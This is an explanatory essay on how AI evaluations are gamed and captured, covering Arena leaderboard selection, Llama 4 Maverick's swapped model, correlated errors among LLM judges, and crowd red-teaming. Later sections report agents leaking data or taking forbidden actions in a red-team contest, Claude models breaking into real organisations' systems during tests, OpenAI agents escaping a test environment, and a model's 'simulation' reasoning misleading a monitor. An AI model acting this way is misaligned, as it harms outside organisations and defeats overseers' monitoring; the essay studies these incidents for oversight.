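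Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a machine judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence of gains on the leaderboard itself. Arena is right that the number measures only performance on ArenaHard. The original abstract claimed gains of up to 112 percent "on the arena distribution", and the later conference version names ArenaHard instead. But Arena's own researchers built ArenaHard as a stand-in for the leaderboard, and its rankings had a 98.6 percent correlation with the leaderboard's. That correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts, for example if the model learned habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. Still, it would be surprising if so large a gain on ArenaHard came with none on the leaderboard.

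The researchers' conclusion that the gain was specific to Arena is less clear. Their evidence is that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 64.4 and 66.5 percent. Practice at answering people's questions probably wouldn't teach a model much biology or law, but it could easily make the model a better assistant outside Arena. A test on conversations from another chat service would have been more informative.

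Some prompts also repeat. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with one month's prompts already has a small part of the next month's test.

The conference version of the paper no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its abstract, but it keeps the central finding that one company tested 27 private versions. That finding and the unequal shares of data still hold after Arena's reply, but the claims about the size of the advantage hold only in a weaker form.

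### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena (Willison quotes the text). That score put it in second place. People who downloaded Maverick found that it was noticeably different from the experimental version.

In response to complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model in these battles consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. With style control on, it fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the version that anyone could download, which came 32nd. Scores in that part of the table were close together, so the 30-place gap exaggerates the difference in quality, but the downloadable model was clearly not the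 one that had ranked second.

LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers." However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had no specific rule against customised models. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name, but it had not told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

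Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions and blamed the uneven quality on early problems at the services running the model. Neither point explains why Meta had entered a different version. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit." Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

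If LeCun is right, each score could have been correct for the model that produced it. But readers would have assumed that the scores all came from one model that was good at everything, and Meta had no such model. Luck had little to do with this, because even the best of 27 identical versions would score only about 13 points too high on average, and a model picked by luck would still have been the model that people downloaded.

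### What Arena changed

Arena has since dealt fairly well with luck and with switched models. It has done much less about selection itself.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to ban developers from withdrawing scores, keep the scores of all tested versions public, and limit how many versions each company could test. The April 2026 policy adopts none of these proposals. Companies may test several versions of an unreleased model, subject to Arena's capacity. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they can withdraw a version before its test is finished. Once a model is public, its developer can't stop the test or hold back the score. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of versions tested, which Willison's footnote would have disclosed.

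To guard against lucky scores, Arena marks a score as preliminary if some of the votes date from before the model's release, and removes the mark after enough fresh votes. This is stricter than the rule in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, which applied a similar label only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the old rule set the number of fresh votes at 2,000, while the new one requires only "enough".

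If Arena keeps the early votes in the calculation, the effect of early luck shrinks only as new votes arrive. A score that was ten points too high by luck after 3,000 early votes would be six points too high after another 2,000, and about two after 12,000. Discarding the early votes when a model is released would remove the problem immediately, but the score would be less precise for the first few weeks.

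Another new rule responds directly to the Llama 4 affair. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must then release the model within two weeks, and Arena removes the score if the released model turns out to differ from the tested one. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops a sentence that had let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A company could have used those instructions to ask for the kind of answers that win votes.

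Arena has partly addressed some of the paper's other complaints. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but still gives only examples of its reasons for retiring them. It also guarantees that every battle includes at least one public model and that at least a fifth of battles include only public models, so private versions can still appear in up to four fifths of battles.

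### Selection on fixed tests

Developers can also choose which central benchmark scores to report, and they don't need anyone's permission. If two companies have equally good models, and each model is equally likely to score higher on any of 20 benchmarks, each company will come out ahead on about ten. Each can then publish an accurate table that shows only the benchmarks where its model beat the other.

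Companies can also choose the test settings. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified than the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the test himself. Ehud Reiter (2025) concludes in a blog post on leaderboard gaming that OpenAI had adjusted the benchmark in a way that could perhaps be justified but made comparison with other systems meaningless. An outsider's lower score doesn't prove this, because a company may know better how to run its own model. But a reader who compares o1's score with a competitor's needs to know that the two models were tested under different conditions.

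Small marking decisions can change scores a lot, even when nobody is trying to cheat. The testing company Artificial Analysis originally rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that when it began accepting them, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's overall index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. The new rule seems fairer, but a developer that knew both results could reasonably argue for whichever rule suited its model.

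Third, developers can choose how many attempts a model gets. If a model's score typically varies by one point from run to run, publishing the best of five runs adds about 1.2 points. Counting a question as solved when any of several attempts succeeds can add far more, and would have given perfect scores to the top five models on *Humanity's First Exam*.

A central evaluator can prevent most selective disclosure by running every model itself, fixing the settings in advance and publishing every result, but few do all three. The AI Security Institute has a good reason to withhold sensitive results, but readers can't tell whether those results would have changed their conclusions.

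### Training for the leaderboard

A company that wants a high place on a leaderboard can train new versions to do well on the test, as well as choose among finished ones. Chen, Zhang and Hardt study this in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). According to the summary in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), they ask whether a leaderboard still ranks models by their underlying quality once every developer has responded strategically in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text.

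Suppose model A's true score is 1500 points and model B's is 1490, and each company can add 30 points by training for the leaderboard. If neither does, A leads by 10. If only B's company does, B leads by 20, so A's company has to do the same to regain the lead. The scores are then 1530 and 1520. The order is right again, but both scores are inflated, and both companies have spent money on leaderboard training that they could have spent on something else.

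The order stays correct only because both companies gained the same amount. If A's company has less Arena data and can add only ten points, B ranks above A, 1520 to 1510. Unequal access to data therefore matters even to readers who care only about the order.

Using a collection of tests instead of one should make such training more difficult. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a collection like an election, with the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. This measures how well the collection would resist deliberate contamination, without requiring evidence of whether anyone has cheated. It doesn't cover developers that train on similar tasks without using the real questions.

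Training for a leaderboard may also change what companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models developers who divide a limited budget among abilities that some companies can improve more cheaply than others. Earlier research found that competition can encourage companies to specialise, but a single popular ranking gives them all the same target. A company that could cheaply make its model better at admitting uncertainty has little reason to do so if voters prefer confident answers.

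## Independence: when many evaluators know more than one

Using several evaluators is one way to depend less on any single leaderboard or institute. Having many evaluators can help through averaging or searching. In averaging, many people judge the same thing and their mistakes partly cancel out, as in an Arena ranking. In searching, many people look for a problem in different places, and only one of them needs to find it. If 300 people try to make a chatbot reveal a customer's address and one succeeds, that shows the chatbot can reveal it, even though the other 299 failed.

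How to combine evaluators' verdicts depends on which of these they are doing. A majority vote among red-teamers on whether a model is safe would overrule the one person who had broken it. If nine judges marked each essay and only the harshest mark counted, almost every essay would fail.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for averaging is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its premises: a group chooses between exactly two options, everyone votes for one of them, all members are equally likely to be right, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

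If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*,*k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*,*k*) again counts the ways to pick *k* out of *n*. At 60 percent individual accuracy, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. At 40 percent accuracy the effect reverses. A majority of 11 is then right only 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2 percent.

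The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as which of two explanations is accurate, and not to questions of preference.

Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because people who never communicate can still be misled by the same evidence, share the same assumptions or sit in the same hot room. AI evaluators may share test questions, an LLM judge, a developer's instructions or a funder. If three institutes grade with the same LLM judge, its mistakes will appear in all three reports.

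Suppose voters are asked which of two answers is more accurate. For 80 percent of the pairs nothing misleads them, and each voter is right 70 percent of the time. For the other 20 percent the wrong answer sounds more confident, and each voter is right only 30 percent of the time. A majority of 101 voters will be right about nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy will stay at about 80 percent however many more people vote. Each voter is right 62 percent of the time overall, so if their mistakes were independent, the same majority would be right about 99 percent of the time.

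The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Given the misleading circumstances, the votes may well be independent, but the voters are no longer competent. It therefore rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones. The weaker claim holds in the example too, since 80 percent is much better than 62 percent.

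### How many votes a crowd is worth

Statisticians can express the cost of shared mistakes as a smaller number of independent votes. Let *r* be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *n* judges who are right:

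*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *m* independent judges the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.3, 100 judges are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3, independent ones. Adding another thousand would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made calls on the same stocks on the same days. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Each model was right about 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time, but the actual majority vote was right only 59.9 percent of the time, no better than a single model.

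### Panels of LLM judges

Panels of LLM judges are tempting because they are much cheaper than panels of people. Those who use them hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

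Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs. Choosing the best available models for a panel can therefore make its members' mistakes more alike.

Faulty answer keys may explain some of the extra agreement among the strongest models, though they probably can't explain a gap as large as 60 percent against 33. If the official answer is wrong, as many were in Humanity's Last Exam, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked as making the same mistake. The better the models, the more often this will happen.

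Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using each judge's own answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

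Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

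The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second set of the same kind, the best member was right 84.2 percent of the time and the panel 77.7 percent, but an evaluator without an answer key couldn't have known which judge was best. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another.

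When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. A unanimous verdict from these judges is therefore much less conclusive than it seems.

Kohli estimates that ten people would have provided between four and six independent votes on these questions, roughly twice as many as the models provided. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor because the answer most people gave was treated as correct. When most people made the same mistake, a model that avoided it was marked wrong.

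A third study, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. They had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Li and Hai's model, each verdict depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all the judges and partly the judge's own. Adding judges averages away only the individual part. Even an infinitely large majority would still have an error rate of

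Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where *p* is a judge's accuracy, *ρ* the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Openly available models from different families had an average *ρ* of about 0.6. If each judge is 80 percent accurate, infinitely many of them together would still be wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one judge. Judges' errors correlate less strongly than their hidden scores, so at this accuracy a *ρ* of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between errors, close to Kohli's 0.39 for different models and different tasks.

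Asking one model several times barely helped. The typical correlation between its repeated verdicts was 1.00, and taking the majority of three verdicts reduced losses by only 0.001.

The correlation between two models also depends heavily on the task. In Kohli's study, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between their errors on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured only 0.12 between them, on 62 tasks where a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.4, and the studies did not necessarily use the same versions of the models. Even so, an evaluator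 has to measure how independent two judges are on the kind of question it wants them to judge, rather than rely on published figures.

### When to stop adding judges

If a panel's errors are strongly correlated, adding a different kind of check will usually help more than adding another model. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests whether judges on a panel tend to miss the same false claims when they judge facts from memory. Where that risk is high, it does not accept the panel's approval alone and has the claim checked against evidence.

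An evaluator can also change how many judges must agree. Wrongly approving a dangerous answer is often worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one, and a simple majority is then the wrong rule. Li and Hai chose thresholds using half of their test items and tried them on the other half, varying how bad one mistake was relative to the other. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 with majority voting, 52.50 when the threshold reflected how bad each mistake was, and 50.77 when they also accounted for correlations. Most of the improvement came from weighing the two mistakes, which doesn't require measuring correlations.

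At the strictest threshold, one objection is enough to reject an answer. The panel has then stopped averaging and started searching.

### Searching for faults

If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of finding a particular fault, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 300 testers each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a fault, the probability that at least one of them finds it is about 95 percent. The group is good at finding faults because only one tester has to succeed, even though a majority vote among them would almost certainly miss the fault.

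Independence matters in a search for faults because extra testers add little if they look in the same places as the others. Suppose a fault appears only when users write in Welsh, 5 percent of potential testers speak Welsh, and each Welsh speaker has a 20 percent chance of finding it. A randomly chosen tester then has a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. At least one of 300 such testers will find it about 95 percent of the time, while 300 testers from an office where nobody speaks Welsh never will. A mediocre tester with an unusual background can therefore be a better recruit than another excellent one who thinks like the rest.

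The formula also shows that an unsuccessful search may prove little. If 300 testers find nothing, there probably isn't a fault that each had a 1 percent chance of finding. But if each tester had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a fault, the group would find it only about 3 percent of the time, and the fault would have many chances to appear in a product with a hundred million users.

### Public red-teaming contests

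Red-teaming contests use this kind of search. An early large one took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON 31 hacking conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make language models from eight companies break their rules. Each person had a short session at a laptop. The models were chatbots, so they could produce harmful text but do little else.

The company Gray Swan AI ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, this time with agents that could use simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 of these attempts made an agent break a policy, for example by leaking private data or taking a forbidden financial action. The sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

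Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour that the contest targeted. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially when the first model was hard to break. Size and general ability had little to do with resistance to attack. Models therefore share weaknesses, much as LLM judges share mistakes, and if a company runs a second model as a backup, the same attack may defeat both.

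Even 1.8 million attempts don't make a search exhaustive. Spread evenly over 44 scenarios and 22 models, that is about 1,860 per combination. If one attempt in a thousand would expose a certain fault, 1,860 independent attempts would have an 84 percent chance of finding it. The actual attempts were not independent, because people reuse what has worked before.

The organisers turned the results into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and tested 19 models on it, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack caused a violation for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private and update it through later contests. A central evaluator therefore now holds the attacks that the crowd supplied and reports the scores.

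### Why successes aren't a failure rate

The contest's data give very different rates of agent misbehaviour depending on what is counted. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. The average by user session, which can contain many attempts, was 12.7 percent. By type of behaviour, the rate was 100 percent, because every model failed at least once on each type.

These rates don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary use, where few people are trying to make them fail. A customer asking about a refund might cause a violation once in a million conversations, or much more often for reasons no contestant thought to exploit. The contest's rates also depend on the participants' skill, what the prizes rewarded and how long people had to learn. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it should because it joined late, after participants had practised for weeks.

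A low success rate per attempt is not reassuring about deliberate attacks either, because an attacker with a computer can easily make 100 attempts. If each attempt had a 3.4 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts vary a lot in quality and resemble one another.

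### Noise and duplicates

Open contests attract poor submissions and many copies of the same idea, as critics often point out. Gray Swan received 1.8 million attempts, too many for people to read, so it used AI systems to judge them, with human experts from AISI and its American counterpart available for appeals. If the automatic judge had wrongly accepted 1 percent of the failed attempts, it would have added about 17,000 false successes. Appeals were unlikely to correct those, because participants had no reason to challenge a mistake in their favor.

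The contest's 62,000 successes represent far fewer separate faults, because many of the attacks were near-copies of one another. With only small changes, one attack worked on 58 percent of the behaviours when the target was Gemini 1.5 Flash. Part of the prize money rewarded the number of successes, which encourages people to repeat what works, though another part went to the first person to break a model, which encourages them to look for something new.

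Neither problem ruins a search for faults the way it would ruin a ranking based on average votes, because bad submissions don't make a real fault disappear. They mostly add to the time spent checking. Gray Swan's organisers dealt with them by applying a stricter LLM judge and then keeping at most five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. They ended up with 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 across 22 models and 44 behaviours, so good examples were plentiful even after filtering. But a larger crowd produces more to check, and somebody has to pay for enough competent people to do it.

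### A second look at Anthropic's tests

An organisation searching alone can miss things because it doesn't look in the right place. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

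In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic realised that its first search, which had relied on AI agents, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

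Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident. But preparing for an outside investigation gave Anthropic a reason to collect the material again, and this second collection exposed a gap in the first. Rereading the runs it already had, however carefully, would probably not have helped.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many things two searches have both missed. If one search finds *a* things, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b*/*c*. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its last search found four, including the same three, so the estimate is 3 × 4/3 = 4, which would leave nothing to find. But the method assumes that the searches are independent, and both of these relied on AI to recognise an incident. The last search also began after Anthropic knew what the four cases looked like. Both searches will miss any kind of incident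 that the AI fails to recognise.

One model's mistaken account can mislead another. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, which had kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. This was not the system that searched the 481 million transcripts.

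The second look also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. The July report alone gave too reassuring a picture, even though nobody had hidden anything.

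Both accounts still come from Anthropic. Its agreement with METR initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, and as of 5 November METR's list of publications did not include a report on the incidents. Other cases provide better evidence that outsiders can find what insiders miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both companies had large security teams and strong reasons to look for the vulnerabilities themselves.

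### Reporting a fault safely

A search is useful only if people can report what they find. In software security, researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw privately, give it time to prepare a fix and then publish. Researchers can disclose AI flaws the same way, but some of these flaws affect many companies at once. The attacks in Gray Swan's contest often worked on several models, so someone who reported an attack only to the developer of the model they had tested would leave users of the other models exposed. Telling every developer would help those users but also increase the risk of a leak before anyone had a fix.

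Outside testers also need legal protection, because developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A developer may not be able to tell a careful researcher from a criminal until the researcher files a report. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban testers who follow agreed rules, such as stopping when they come across personal data and reporting it promptly. Contest entrants have permission to test while the contest lasts, but someone who finds a fault a week after it ends may not, and might sensibly decide not to report it.

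A developer can waive only its own legal rights against a tester. The systems that Claude broke into belonged to other organisations, and a safe harbour from Anthropic wouldn't stop those organisations from suing a tester who had caused the same damage. Testers of agents that can reach the internet therefore need a properly closed environment as well as a safe harbour.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it much more than a safe harbour would. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. This allows a deeper investigation, but inviting one organisation doesn't help other outsiders who notice a fault.

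Disclosure can also make honest companies look bad. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue of agent misbehaviour, 18 come from its own tests and 24 from public documents. Of those 24, Anthropic had published 21 and OpenAI three. A company that publishes nothing adds nothing to this count, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse. Companies gave METR the other two incidents on condition of anonymity. Anonymity keeps companies from looking worse for being open, but readers can't tell which company's agents were involved.

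## Capture: who pays, chooses and admits the evaluator

Evaluators with different staff, methods and data can still depend on the same company. An evaluator is captured when its work bends towards the interests of those it evaluates. The idea comes from economics, where George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often end up with regulation that mainly benefits them.

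A captured evaluator favours those who pay, choose or admit it, and it can do so without reporting anything false. A testing company that hopes for more work might leave out a test its client dislikes, or move a worrying result from the summary to an appendix. Every number in its report could be correct, and its staff could sincerely believe they had been fair. Capture differs from fraud, in which an evaluator reports something it knows to be false, and from honest error, in which it gets something wrong for reasons unrelated to who benefits. The question writers for Humanity's Last Exam presumably made honest errors when they put wrong answers in the key.

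The best sign of capture is that an evaluator's mistakes mostly favor the developer. If an evaluator makes 20 honest mistakes, about ten should help the developer, and 17 or more would do so by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time. But counting the mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and outsiders seldom know them for an unreleased AI model.

People who worry about capture in AI evaluation argue that evaluators depend on developers for money, access, information or future jobs, and that this dependence shifts their judgement, perhaps without their noticing. Readers can't see the shift, so they can't correct for it. There is strong evidence that AI evaluators depend on developers, but much weaker evidence that this has changed their conclusions.

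### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems that the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and has access to the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing when it published this account. Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

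Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them this, and it later admitted that it should have. But Epoch needed permission from OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tested, to publicly name the company as the funder. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's December announcement of its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. It clarified this only after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

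There is no public evidence that OpenAI misused its access. The company denied training on FrontierMath problems or using them to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no good way to check. A developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which areas of maths to focus on in training.

Epoch's later behaviour is some evidence against capture. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, whereas OpenAI had announced more than 25 percent in December. Epoch suggested innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Still, an evaluator determined to please its funder would probably have kept quiet about the gap.

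Epoch AI has since acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the questions or by offering any company controlled access for a fee. Equal access would prevent any one company from having an advantage, but the fees could make Epoch dependent on developers as a group.

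Epoch now relies mainly on donations, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Much of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. This connection to Anthropic is much weaker than a contract with a developer, and the public list lets readers see it. But it's hard to find a large donor who is interested in AI and has no financial or ideological stake in how it develops.

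### What Arena sells

Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. *LMArena*, Zhang's profile for an investment research group, describes AI developers as Arena's primary customers and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

Arena introduced its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. The service gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the December figure. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the revenue doesn't automatically recur. Arena therefore depends more on keeping its customers happy, because a dissatisfied laboratory can buy fewer evaluations the next month.

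In October investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That is about 31 times its annualised revenue in June, so they must expect sales to grow a lot. The lead investors, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, have both backed companies near the top of Arena's rankings. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI.

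Arena replies that its public rankings are free and follow published rules, which apply whether or not a developer buys anything. This is a good answer to the crudest version of the worry, that companies can pay for a higher score, and nobody has produced evidence that they can.

The reply is a weaker answer to the concern that the rules themselves favour Arena's customers. Many of Arena's decisions, such as which votes to discard and what developers must disclose, could reasonably go either way. An organisation that favoured its customers slightly in each of these decisions could produce a biased leaderboard even if it applied every rule consistently.

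Arena still doesn't require companies to disclose how many versions of a model they tested privately. Its sales of evaluations can't explain why private testing began, because its rules on unreleased models date from March 2024, a year and a half before the sales started. The sales do give Arena a reason to keep the number of versions secret, but an unpaid academic project would also have had a reason, the fear that developers would stop submitting models.

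Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. Developers want its data largely because the public takes the rankings seriously, and being caught selling places would ruin its business. This incentive protects readers against manipulation that somebody is likely to discover, but does less to prevent convenient rules that nobody can show to be dishonest. Arena's Alignment Index, which found leading models deleting files without permission, at least suggests that the company will publish results its customers may dislike.

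### Access as payment

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations and won't take any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing any conflicts it can't remove.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Its director, Beth Barnes, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that several laboratories provided free access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. Any of them could withdraw that access without giving a reason. Barnes also mentioned how hard it is to compete with AI companies' salaries, which create another kind of dependence because an evaluator's staff may hope to work for a developer one day.

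METR's donors also include AISI, so if METR reviews the institute's July 2026 incident, as AISI said it intended, METR will be investigating one of its funders. An evaluator that takes no money from developers is therefore not necessarily independent of everyone it evaluates.

Developers also set terms when they let evaluators see unreleased models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its public report. METR said at the time that this wasn't true of any other report on its website. OpenAI could therefore delay or block an assessment of its own model, though readers knew it had this power.

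The terms were better in 2026, when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The investigators added a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not agree on how to describe. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least learn that something important is missing.

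OpenAI still influenced the report in ways that are harder to judge. After receiving the company's feedback, the investigators made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Many of these changes may have improved it. But capture is difficult to detect in changes of emphasis, because a report's emphasis can favour the company even when every sentence is true.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that it asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events leading to the incident occurred. OpenAI's own report covered what happened before and after. Even a completely candid evaluator can miss a decision made before the period it was allowed to examine.

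An evaluator can't check every claim, even when the developer cooperates. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many claims, and that METR's methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It also considered the review much closer than earlier work to the outside scrutiny it wanted.

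Barnes has written that many researchers, including herself, have felt unable to share honest criticism of laboratories beyond a small group of trusted people. She considers confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power the biggest reasons. Her testimony is the most direct evidence that dependence on laboratories changes what evaluators say, but it doesn't show that METR has softened any particular finding.

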